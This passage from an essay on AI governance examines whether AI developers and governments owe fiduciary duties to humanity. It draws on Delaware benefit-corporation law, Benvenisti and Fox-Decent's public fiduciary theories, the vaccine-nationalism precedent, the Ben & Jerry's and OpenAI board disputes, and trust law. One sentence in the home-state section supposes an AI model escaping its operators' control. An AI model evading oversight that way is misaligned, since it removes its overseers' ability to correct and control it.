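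Suppose releasing a model now, without six more months of testing, would earn a developer an extra $10 billion and be worth another $10 billion to its customers. The early release would also add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing outsiders $50 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, far more than the combined gain. But if the company is worth $1.1 trillion, its stockholders cannot lose more than that, so their expected loss is at most $1.1 billion, and if profit were the only consideration, the company should release the model.

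Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to wait, but it is much harder to show that they have a duty to. If they study the danger, have no conflict of interest and decide that the benefits justify the risk, a plaintiff has to show that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would agree. That would be difficult if other developers were taking similar risks. The MPower ruling may protect even less careful directors. Taken literally, it requires a failure on all three interests, so it would protect a board that studied its sales forecasts carefully but neglected the danger.

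The duty forbids a board from adopting a policy of disregarding the mission or approving a plan that no sensible person would accept. But a well-advised board seeking profit would seldom approve such a plan, and it could achieve most of what it wanted without announcing that it was disregarding the mission.

The public benefit corporation form gives directors more freedom than it takes away. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis said the offer was so high that Twitter's directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. A public benefit corporation's board could have refused. The freedom to refuse a buyer it does not trust could matter a great deal to an AI developer, but its board could still accept the offer if it preferred the money.

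### An undefined balance

Latsonas objects that Delaware's courts have never defined the balance. Until they do, he expects public benefit corporations to enjoy a good reputation while continuing to put shareholders first. He quotes Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, a clothing company that is a public benefit corporation. Curtis worries that managers can cite several competing aims to avoid real scrutiny, and that they have wide leeway in reporting on their own success. The MPower ruling, issued a month before the essay, addresses how a board must inform itself but not how much profit it should give up to avoid a given amount of harm.

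Defenders can reply that company law is full of open standards. "Good faith" and "reasonable care" are no more precise than "balance", and judges have worked out what they mean case by case. In *Meinhard v. Salmon*, Latsonas's own example of strict fiduciary duty, the New York court described the duty between business partners in lofty and general terms, then applied it to a man who had secretly taken a valuable lease for himself. The ruling gave later partners a much better idea of what they could not do.

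That process depends on lawsuits. Partners and stockholders sue because their own money is at stake, but the people a public benefit is meant to help cannot sue, and the safe harbour discourages the stockholders who can. As a result, courts have made very little law on how to balance mission against profit since Delaware created the form in 2013.

The better reply is that people who can choose directors do not need a court to define the balance between mission and profit. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* described the Trust as a way to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit and purpose in the company's most consequential decisions. OpenAI's lawyers likewise stressed that the nonprofit could remove the company's directors at any time and for any reason. With that power, the nonprofit would not need to prove that a director had broken the law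 before dismissing her.

This also weakens the objection in the second *Not For Private Gain* letter that replacing directors might change nothing. Because the statute protects almost any informed balance, replacements could put the mission first nearly every time, or do the same for profit. In practice, the balance depends largely on who appoints the board and whether they use that power.

People with voting control of a company may have less power than they seem to if the company must keep raising money. Investors without votes can still refuse to invest, or set conditions. The investors who gave OpenAI $6.6 billion in 2024 did not control the nonprofit's board, but the terms of their investment pushed OpenAI to reorganise. Anthropic's founders and trustees can outvote public stockholders, but at the end of September 2026 the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments,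 about a seventh of what it had committed to spend. If its sales disappoint, it will need new money from investors who can demand a different balance between mission and profit.

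## The view that power creates a trust for all humanity, and the claims of the home state

The main difficulty in treating AI developers as trustees was that nobody had given them power to use on the public's behalf. Governments are in a similar position, since most people never chose their state, yet writers since Cicero have described public office as a trust. Supporters of public fiduciary theory follow that tradition in holding that power over people brings fiduciary duties whether or not those people agreed to it, and some extend the duties to foreigners. If the duties do extend that far, a government that controls advanced AI owes something to the whole world, and perhaps a company does too. But a government also has citizens who elect it and pay for it, and it can order the companies on its territory to put those citizens first.

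### What a state owes foreigners

In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti compares states to the owners of small flats in one crowded high-rise that nobody can leave. This comparison replaces an older picture of states as large estates separated by rivers or deserts. One owner's actions now affect neighbours who have no say in them.

In his summary of the article (*AJIL Symposium*, 2013), Benvenisti gives three reasons why states owe those neighbours something. First, people cannot run their own lives if foreign governments make the decisions that shape them. Second, governments must recognise the equal worth of all individuals, so they have to justify treating foreigners differently. Third, each state keeps everyone else out of part of an earth that belongs to all.

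The duties he derives are deliberately small. A state must take foreigners' interests into account, give those it affects a voice in its decisions, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. It might have to accept a loss only in a catastrophe. It may have good reasons to put its own citizens first. It owes these minimum duties even to states that do not return them.

Suppose a government laboratory's AI model finds a security flaw in software that hospitals in forty countries use. Once the hospitals at home are safe, the government loses almost nothing by telling the other countries how to repair the flaw, so it should tell them. Sharing the model itself might mean losing a military advantage, so the government could refuse after hearing the other countries' case and giving its reasons. If attackers were already shutting down hospitals across a continent, the government might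 also have to lend engineers and computing power. But if its own intelligence agency used the flaw for spying, sharing the repair would mean losing a source of intelligence, and Benvenisti's minimum would no longer require it outside a catastrophe.

Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent developed a more demanding theory in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). *The Internal Morality of International Law* (Fox-Decent and Criddle, 2018) restates the theory as the claim that international law lets states hold public powers on condition that they use them on behalf of everyone subject to those powers. Two principles support this condition. The first is that nobody may use another person merely as a means. The second is that nobody may hold arbitrary power over another, even without abusing it. Under the second principle, a benevolent ruler with unchecked control of a powerful AI system would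 still be wronging people.

A policy meets their standard if it can be understood as done on behalf of the people it burdens. Health warnings on cigarette packets can meet it even though they limit a manufacturer's freedom of expression, but torture cannot. The theory covers foreigners most clearly in the case of refugees. If every state could turn an exile away, she would be trespassing wherever she went, and nobody could say that the earth was divided into states on her behalf. So states must act for humanity as well as for their own people, and must balance the two duties when they conflict.

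The theories differ over whom a state owes duties to. Benvenisti includes anyone the state's policies might affect. Fox-Decent and Criddle start from people under the state's authority, such as a detainee or an asylum seeker at the border. A clerk in Nairobi who loses her job to an American AI model is affected by American policy but is not under American authority. Benvenisti's theory therefore covers her more easily, though it entitles her to little more than a hearing.

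In 2025 the International Court of Justice used Benvenisti's phrase "trustees of humanity" in an advisory opinion on climate change, when discussing fairness to later generations. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, reads the opinion as support for his view that states must consider others. The opinion concerned greenhouse gases, so applying it to AI would take a further argument.

The language of trusteeship also has a bad history. European powers said they were improving the welfare of Africans when they divided the continent at Berlin in 1885, and the League of Nations later used trusteeship to justify a new form of colonial rule. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, argues that this history is a reason to keep the word, since we ask trustees for accounts because we do not have confidence in them. He thinks "stewardship" is worse because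 it lacks the associations that warn people about abuse. The duties he proposes also limit powerful states and give them no new right to intervene elsewhere. An AI company that claims to act for humanity usually offers the claim as a reason to let it build the technology, rather than as a limit on its power.

### Whether states are enough like trustees

The legal scholar Seth Davis doubts that private law can settle what states owe. In *The Private Law State* (2018), he argues that borrowing from it creates two problems, and that reducing one makes the other worse. Detailed rules fit badly, because a state has responsibilities that no private trustee has, while general ideas such as loyalty do not decide the case. His example is *United States v. Jicarilla Apache Nation*, in which the Supreme Court refused to make the federal government disclose information about its management of a tribe's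 trust, as a private trustee would have to. The government held property for the tribe's benefit, but the Court thought its public responsibilities made it different from a private trustee.

Both problems arise with AI. A strict no-conflict rule would bar a government from deciding who gets its model, because the government's own citizens want the model too. If "due regard for foreigners" replaces that rule, the government can decide, but that standard does not determine whether it should share the model with a country such as Brazil.

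Fox-Decent and Criddle reply that they never claimed the bare idea of a fiduciary could answer such questions. Their answers come from the two principles about using people and holding arbitrary power, which they think best explain both fiduciary law and much of international law. This largely meets Davis's point about method, but it means the argument rests mostly on those principles, and someone who rejects them will not be persuaded by the fact that trustees have duties. Paul Miller, whose account of fiduciary power supports the case for strict duties, is wary of such extensions. *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, which he wrote with Samuel Bray, criticises a related attempt to read fiduciary duties into the US Constitution as both bad fiduciary law and bad constitutional law.

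Leib and Galoob raise a different objection in *Fiduciary Political Theory*. They argue that a fiduciary has to think about the beneficiary's interests, and for the right reasons, whereas international law mostly governs what states do. They imagine a state that refuses to extradite anyone to a second state, purely to please a third. Its officials do not know that the second state tortures prisoners, so the policy protects people by accident. They say the policy breaks no human rights rule, though a fiduciary who acted for such a reason would be in breach.

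Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016), in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, answer that fiduciary law often ignores motives too. A trustee who buys the trust's house without permission is in breach even if she meant well. They add that international law does examine how states decide. In *Agiza v. Sweden*, the UN Committee Against Torture held that a state can break the torture convention by deporting someone in reckless disregard of a serious risk, even if that person is never tortured. Courts also usually ask a state that restricts a right to show that its reasons were proportionate.

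The reply is convincing about motives. But a duty to give proportionate reasons is much weaker than a trustee's undivided loyalty, and a government can fulfil it while favouring its own people. For AI, the theory gives foreigners a good claim to be heard and given an explanation. Whether they have a claim to the technology itself depends on how far a state may prefer its citizens.

### The case for putting citizens first

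Citizens have three main arguments for priority. They authorise the government, set the terms on which it holds office, and can remove it. They fund what it does, and would bear the losses if a public AI laboratory failed. They also have duties to each other that they do not have to foreigners, because they obey the same laws, fund the same pensions and may have to fight in the same army. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave a strong version of this view in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argued that people can demand equal treatment from institutions that coerce them in their own name, while humanitarian duties, such as relieving severe need, extend to everyone.

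Cosmopolitans, who give people equal moral weight wherever they live, can accept some national priority. Robert Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), compared states to doctors in a hospital. Patients do better if each has an assigned doctor than if every doctor tries to treat everyone a little. Being assigned to a particular doctor does not make a patient more valuable, and if that doctor cannot help, the others must. In the same way, states look after their own citizens as a division of labour within a duty to everyone. That division works badly for a technology that only a few countries can build, because most people's own state cannot provide it or protect them from it.

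The three arguments are also weaker for a private company than for a government laboratory. American voters did not elect the boards of OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies raise money and sell products around the world, and they depend on Taiwanese chips made with Dutch machines and on text from many countries. OpenAI promised in its Charter to use any influence over AGI for "the benefit of all", with no exception for nationality. Such a company has little reason of its own to prefer Americans, although American law may require it to.

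### The vaccine precedent

Governments faced a similar choice in 2020 and 2021, when there were too few COVID-19 vaccines. Ezekiel Emanuel and eighteen colleagues proposed the Fair Priority Model in *An Ethical Framework for Global Vaccine Allocation* (2020). Doses would go first where they prevented the most premature death, then where they also did most to reduce poverty and economic damage, and finally where the virus was spreading fastest. The World Health Organization instead planned to start by giving countries doses in proportion to their populations. Emanuel and colleagues objected that two countries of equal size might need very different amounts. (The general case for distributing by need comes later.)

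Under their model, a government could favour its own residents by keeping enough doses to hold the average number of people each patient infected below one, but no more than that while other countries were unable to control their outbreaks. In a country of 50 million where each patient would otherwise infect three others, a government with a single-dose vaccine that fully blocked transmission would need to immunise just over two-thirds of the population, or about 33.3 million people. The doses for the other 16.7 million people should go abroad, even if people at home still wanted them.

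Vaccines blocked transmission less well than this, especially as new variants appeared, so a government could say it had never reached the stopping point. In *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021), Emanuel and colleagues proposed instead that a government could keep doses until deaths fell to the level of a bad flu season, a risk that societies already accept without emergency measures.

Few governments observed either limit. Wealthy countries reserved most of the early supply through advance contracts. In March 2021 Italy blocked 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, which had very few infections. The same month India, facing a surge in cases, sharply restricted exports from the Serum Institute, the main early supplier to the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. By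 then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while richer countries were giving boosters.

Some vaccine export bans are more selfish than others. India had a much better excuse than a country whose outbreak was under control, and Italy could point out that Australia's need was less urgent. The trouble was that each government judged its own excuse. COVAX had also made itself vulnerable by relying so heavily on one country. An AI steward that means to serve the world could therefore arrange for servers, staff and suppliers in several countries before any government issues an order.

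Hoarding an AI model is harder to defend than hoarding vaccines because, unlike a vaccine dose, a model can serve foreign users and remain available at home, although computing power is limited. But a government has a security reason to withhold models that can attack computer networks or help design weapons, since a foreign army could use them against the country that shared them. Governments did not have this reason to withhold vaccines in 2021.

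### When the home state gives an order

A trustee must obey the law. Under section 404 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trust can exist only for lawful purposes, so a settlor cannot require a trustee to break the law for the beneficiaries. But a legal order that stops a trustee from doing one thing for the beneficiaries leaves her other duties in place. During the First World War, the Trading with the Enemy Act made American trustees report property they held for German beneficiaries and hand it to a government custodian on demand. The Act protected trustees who complied, but it did not allow them to keep the property or to neglect it before the custodian demanded it.

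If a developer's home government forbids it to offer a model abroad, the developer has to comply. Like a trustee, it should read the order no more broadly than it was written, apply for any available licence, challenge the order if it seems unlawful, and give foreigners whatever help remains legal, such as fixes for flaws the model has found. It should not use the order as an excuse to leave a market it already wanted to abandon.

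The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts and perform them before others. A developer must comply with such an order, but if it volunteers for military work beyond what the order requires, it has to justify that choice to everyone it claims to serve.

An order to keep a risk secret is a harder case, because foreigners cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. But a ban on describing a flaw seldom requires the company to keep selling the model. It could withdraw the model, repair it, or warn officials who are cleared to know. If it stays silent and keeps selling because withdrawal would be expensive, the order accounts only for the silence. If the law leaves no way to serve the trust's purpose, a trustee can ask the court for instructions or resign, and a company can stop developing the model.

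A government that holds AI for its citizens cannot easily claim that the law left it no choice, because it can usually ask the legislature to change the law. It may withhold a model from foreigners if it has weighed their interests and can give a public reason. It may also give its own armed forces priority, but foreigners are the people most likely to be harmed when those forces use the model. Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that a state using force against armed groups abroad should be ready to show publicly that it chose the least harmful means available. On that view, a state that uses AI to select targets would need to give a justification that the people living near those targets could examine.

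Benvenisti's exception for catastrophes matters most when a government wants to hide a risk. A model that has escaped its operators' control will not be confined to one country, and a warning may help other countries far more than it harms the home state. The treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents is a precedent. States adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl. The discussion of enforcement considers whether anyone could sue a government that withheld a warning.

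An international organisation that holds AI for all its member states has no home state in the full sense, and its founding treaty can require it to refuse orders from any one of them. Article 100 of the UN Charter, for example, forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments. But the organisation would still need a building, electricity and chips in some country. In 1988 the United States tried to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's (PLO's) mission to the UN in New York. An American court refused to order the closure, because Congress had not clearly overridden the agreement governing the UN's headquarters. Later that year the United States denied a visa to the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him.

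An international AI body should refuse if its host state orders it to withhold access, serve the host's army or conceal a danger. But the host could cut off the body's electricity, and the body could not temporarily move its data centres abroad. To remain independent, it would need working copies of its models and enough computing power in other countries.

### What governments have done

The American government has mostly asked developers to cooperate rather than ordered them to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Because it is voluntary, a company that harmed foreigners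 could not claim in its defense that the accord compelled it to. The accord also gives foreigners no promise they can enforce.

Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). This comes closer to Benvenisti's duties, because each government would hear from a country that its AI could harm. But nothing in his argument reserves that hearing for powerful countries, and more than six billion people live outside the United States and China.

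Since 2022, binding US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on the ground that the chips could strengthen China's armed forces. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began considering each one, on conditions that included protecting supply to American customers. In August, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026).

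The two purposes of these rules need different defences. Limiting chips for weapons is compatible with a duty to humanity if it makes war less likely or less destructive, though some of the burden falls on Chinese hospitals and universities. Protecting American buyers from shortages is a way of putting compatriots first. Benvenisti would allow it, because Americans would lose something if their government yielded. Under a rule like Emanuel's, the government would have to say how much supply was enough.

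Enforcement of OpenAI's mission has a similar local tilt, because the attorneys general responsible for it answer to the voters of California and Delaware. *Not for Private Gain* described the beneficiaries as "the public (including the people of California and Delaware)". About 40 million people live in the two states, roughly half of one per cent of humanity. Their attorneys general might well protect everyone when the danger is the same everywhere. But if OpenAI proposed to move jobs or tax revenue out of California to serve poorer countries better, California's attorney general, who is responsible for defending the company's mission to humanity, would have to explain to Californians why he had not objected.

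## The view that a duty owed to everyone binds no one

Sceptics about a duty to humanity doubt that anyone, even a sincere steward, could tell whether the steward had kept it. Some also argue that appointing people inside a company to guard humanity's interests can make matters worse, and they can cite two boardroom disasters as examples.

### A duty that any decision can satisfy

The man who secretly took the lease in *Meinhard v. Salmon* owed loyalty to one partner in one venture, so the court could easily see that he had breached it. Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty as broad as OpenAI's duty to humanity could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all".

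For example, a developer might have to decide whether to give away a model that translates legal documents as well as a professional. Migrants and small firms would gain, but translators would lose their living. If the developer scores the gain at 10 and the loss at 6, release comes out ahead only when the people who gain get more than 37.5% of the weight. A duty to "all of humanity" does not specify that weight. A steward choosing between two options can defend either one by giving enough weight to someone who is better off under it, and among eight billion people there will nearly always be such a person.

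A rule that everyone counts equally would settle how much weight each person's interests get, but OpenAI's Charter contains no such rule, and someone could just as well read "the benefit of all" to mean that nobody should lose. Corporate form does not settle the weights either. Gadinis (2026), in lecture slides on corporate law and AI, writes that form widens the freedom to choose but "supplies no direction".

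In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a related objection to Balkin and Zittrain's proposal that digital platforms owe fiduciary duties to their users. The directors of a Delaware company already owe loyalty to its stockholders, so a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with it whenever a practice that hurt users raised profits. Balkin would have let platforms keep selling targeted advertising as long as they did not betray users' trust, which Khan and Pozen thought left very little of the duty. They also worried that the duty would make users look protected and distract legislators from stronger measures, such as antitrust law. These criticisms apply more strongly to a duty to humanity, since humanity includes the users, the stockholders and everyone else.

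Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita made a similar case about companies in general in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, had announced a commitment to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved it. Of the 48 that answered, only one said yes, which suggests that the others did not expect to change much. Investors elect directors, and directors' pay often depends on the share price, so directors have little reason to sacrifice profit for anyone else. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds among others, objected to the announcement for a different reason: "Accountability to everyone means accountability to no one."

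A company could try to avoid the incentive problem by giving power to people whom investors do not choose and who have little or no stake in the profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried this.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Guardians choose their own successors and can override investors to serve a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. The company raises money from people who want a return, then lets the guardians decide how much of that return to give up. Fried and Reiter describe guardians as "agents without principals", because nobody they are supposed to protect can instruct or dismiss them. The company also cannot tie their pay to good results, because benefit to society has no agreed measure.

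Most critics expect guardians to do too little, giving way when the company needs money. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that unsupervised guardians may also do too much. In the worst case, which they call "double trouble", the guardians harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board with nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance, while the board protected the brand and the company's "social mission". The governing documents listed eleven social priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows, and called the mission "nonpartisan".

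Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disputes private for two decades. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. In July 2021, the board decided to end sales in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law barred the licensee from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements, so the board could end the settlement sales only if the company left Israel altogether. Unilever said the brand would stay in Israel.

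At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring the Israeli business to him, including the rights to the Hebrew trademarks. He had needed the board's consent to renew his licence, but he can now sell the ice cream there indefinitely. Unilever's market value had also fallen by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but it had published disappointing results in the same period, so not all of the fall can be attributed to the boycott.

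Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott had nothing to do with the company's historical mission, but the directors said it fell squarely within their responsibility for that mission. Eleven written priorities could not settle this disagreement, so the phrase "benefits all of humanity" is unlikely to settle harder ones.

### November 2023 at OpenAI

The second example began on 17 November 2023, when four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The remaining member, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Press reports attributed the decision partly to fears that Altman was bringing products to market too quickly. Microsoft, which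 held 49% of the business, learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That was a fair reading of the documents, and OpenAI had told its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". But the mission could justify either building one of the world's most valuable AI companies or destroying it, which makes it a good example of what sceptics mean by a duty that does not bind.

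On 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. By 22 November the board had given in. Altman returned as chief executive, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept his seat. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the first interim chief executive, later left to start competing companies.

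Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians nearly wiped out the investors and may well have left OpenAI less safe. The danger to investors is fairly clear, since their stakes would have been worth little if OpenAI had lost 700 of its 770 staff. The effect on safety is much less certain, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under Altman if the board had never challenged him. Since the mission concerns humanity rather than OpenAI, researchers who leave to work on safety elsewhere do not necessarily set it back. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the directors may have had other motives, including personal dislike.

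### The investor override

A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can overrule its trustees through a "failsafe" that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Advisers who helped design the Trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required supermajority rises over time because the company will need a firmer commitment as its technology becomes more powerful. They called the whole arrangement "a kind of modest experiment".

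The override limits the damage trustees can do to investors. Fried and Reiter think it may explain why Anthropic has avoided a crisis like OpenAI's. The override also makes the trustees more likely to do too little, because they could lose the Trust's powers if they replaced directors over a lucrative but dangerous model.

Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, six months before the public offering. thezvi reads the later filing as letting founders and employees overrule the Trust if they act together. thezvi also notes that employees vote on special matters through Class E shares, which carry no economic rights and go to employees almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If thezvi is right, the people who can override the trustees may care more about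 the mission than an ordinary investor would. But at the offer price, a founder who gave away 80% would still have about $4 billion at stake.

### How much three companies can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind, and the guardians failed at two of them. Both failures were serious, but Ben & Jerry's had operated for twenty years before its crisis, and two cases cannot establish how often guardians fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This is a reason to check the paper's harsher judgements of the directors against other sources, though it does not make the account wrong.

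The definition also keeps the sample small. Self-appointed trustees control the chocolate maker Hershey, and a self-governing foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter exclude both because the controllers use the companies' profits to fund a school and medical research, and so want much the same thing as other investors. The exclusion is reasonable, but it limits the study to self-appointed controllers whose mission is likely to cost investors money.

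Fried and Reiter do not claim that OpenAI would be better for society without guardians. They advise regulators to expect that few companies will install powerful guardians voluntarily, and that if only one or two do, rivals will take up the profitable projects those companies abandon. They also doubt that OpenAI's present board will repeat the events of 2023, partly because its members were probably chosen to behave differently. They think that in the near term the board may well be tempted to put profit or growth first.

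### Drift towards profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, is about that temptation. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had coined the term "amoral drift" for a problem that can arise in takeovers. A company sacrifices profit to avoid harm, and a bidder who intends to end that sacrifice offers a high price for the company. Each small shareholder knows her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she ignores the harm and sells. The company changes hands even if most of its shareholders would have preferred it to keep avoiding harm.

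In an AI company, the pressure can come from staff and suppliers, even without a takeover. The Harvard chapter calls employees paid in stock "superstakeholders" and argues that they are likely to care more about profit than about the mission. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all of the company's employees sided with him, as did Microsoft, an investor and supplier. The chapter treats his return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments, and suggests that such drift may be inevitable.

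The same five days therefore support both criticisms. The directors used their power in a way that nearly destroyed the company, and their defeat left it with a board less likely to oppose its management. The remedies conflict, because letting investors override the guardians protects investors from recklessness but makes it easier for the company to drift from its mission. Someone who could dismiss guardians for neglecting the mission, but not for reducing profits, might help with both problems. State attorneys general have some of that power over charities, but it is unclear whether they would use it against a company as large as OpenAI.

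### What courts can still check

Charity law is the sceptics' biggest difficulty, because it has for centuries imposed duties towards unnamed members of the public. An English statute of 1601 listed charitable purposes that included relieving the poor and repairing bridges. No traveller could insist that the trustees repair her bridge first, but the trustees could not spend the money on their own houses. Courts will also uphold a gift simply "to charity". Because that purpose is so broad, the trustees may choose between cancer research and a village school without any judge deciding which is better, but they still may not keep the money.

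Sceptics can answer that a trustee who gives money to a school does not usually harm cancer patients by doing so, whereas an AI developer can destroy the livelihoods of translators it claims to serve. Charity law gives no guidance on how to weigh one group's losses against another's gains. The precedent supports a ban on private profit much better than it supports any particular choice about releasing a model.

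Courts can also examine how and why a trustee made a decision without deciding what the best choice was. In *Klug v. Klug* (1918), a mother who was one of her daughter's trustees refused to release money that the daughter needed for a tax bill, because the daughter had married without her consent. The English court ordered the payment. In *Turner v. Turner*, decided in the 1980s, trustees had spent years signing whatever the settlor gave them, often without reading it. The court set aside what they had signed because they had not really decided anything themselves.

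A court could treat a steward the same way. It might have no view on whether free translation is good for humanity, but it could still object if the directors approved the release to raise the share price before selling their own stock, or if none of them had opened the safety team's report. Delaware's safe harbour for public benefit corporations already works partly this way.

Delaware's attorney general took a similar approach to OpenAI's restructuring. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), Rose Chan Loui, who directs a UCLA centre on nonprofits, said the attorney general was examining the process for setting a fair value on the charity's assets and whether the directors were keeping to its purpose. Checking a valuation does not require a theory of what benefits humanity. But when her interviewer asked what would happen to directors who broke their duty, Chan Loui agreed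 that it had "no teeth". An attorney general could remove them and perhaps impose penalties, but insurance would probably cover most of the cost.

Khan and Pozen's problem of two masters can also be partly solved by ranking the masters, as OpenAI Group does by putting the mission first on safety and security issues. Fried and Reiter report that the attorneys general count every decision of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee as such an issue. The committee can therefore bring an issue under the mission-first rule by making a decision about it, so the rule does not need a precise definition of safety.

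These tests would not stop a steward that is honest and careful but wrong. But the guardians in Fried and Reiter's two examples of failure might not have passed even these. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. The first would be a failure to inform themselves, and the second would be a poor reason to use a power they held for the company's mission. Before dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors could have asked how many employees would follow him out, and they could have seen that the answer mattered without knowing what was best for humanity.

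## Beneficiaries or a purpose: what a duty to humanity attaches to

A trust can exist for particular people or for a purpose. If humanity were OpenAI's beneficiary in the legal sense, each of about eight billion people could take OpenAI to court. If OpenAI owes its duty to a purpose that concerns humanity, nobody has that right merely by being human, and any dispute starts from the wording of the purpose. In practice the law allows only a duty to a purpose, because a trust with everyone as its beneficiaries is almost impossible to create.

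### Why a private trust needs beneficiaries

Ann Cracherode left the remainder of her estate to the Bishop of Durham in trust for "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he chose. Her next of kin, William Morice, asked the English Court of Chancery to declare the gift invalid, according to VanHofwegen's *Morice v. The Bishop of Durham*, a summary for law students. The court did so in 1804, and the Lord Chancellor agreed on appeal the next year, so the bishop had to hold the money for her family.

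The first judge, Sir William Grant, explained that there must be somebody for whose benefit a court can enforce the trust. The bishop was the money's legal owner, so if nobody could sue him for misusing it, he could in practice have kept it. A judge would also have struggled to supervise him, since a dinner for rich friends might count as liberality. The resulting rule, the beneficiary principle, requires a private trust to have beneficiaries whom a court can identify.

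A private trust "for the benefit of humanity" would probably fail this test. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* gives the example of *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, in which a court struck down a trust for aims that included "the maintenance of good relations between nations", partly because nobody could enforce it. Naming everyone as a beneficiary would not help. In the 1980s, an English court refused to uphold a county council's trust for any or all of West Yorkshire's 2.5 million inhabitants because so large a group made it unworkable, and humanity is more than 3,000 times larger.

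### Charitable purposes and other purposes

Charitable trusts are exempt from the beneficiary principle because the attorney general can sue in place of the missing beneficiaries. Cracherode's gift fell outside the exemption because some benevolent purposes are not charitable. OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation, not strictly a trust, but it relies on the same exemption, with a charitable purpose that attorneys general can enforce.

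Delaware also allows trusts for purposes that are not charitable. Section 3556 of its trust statute, which CounselStack reproduces, permits any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", so Astor's trust would probably be valid there. The trust's terms or the Court of Chancery appoint an "enforcer", who takes the place of a beneficiary. Someone with more than a general public interest in the purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, unless the terms rule this out. The terms can also give one person the sole right to sue. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* added that last rule in 2025 and applies to trusts whenever they were created, including Anthropic's.

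Replacing beneficiaries with a purpose changes the duty of impartiality. The sister in the family trust had to weigh the widow's interests against the children's because all three were beneficiaries. The trustee of a fund for treating blindness has no beneficiaries to weigh against each other, so she may spend the whole fund on cataract operations in one province if that is a reasonable way to treat blindness. Whether an AI steward must consider a farmer in Kenya as carefully as a customer in Ohio therefore depends on how a court would read the steward's purpose, and the farmer has no right to bring the question to court herself.

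### What is known of Anthropic's trust agreement

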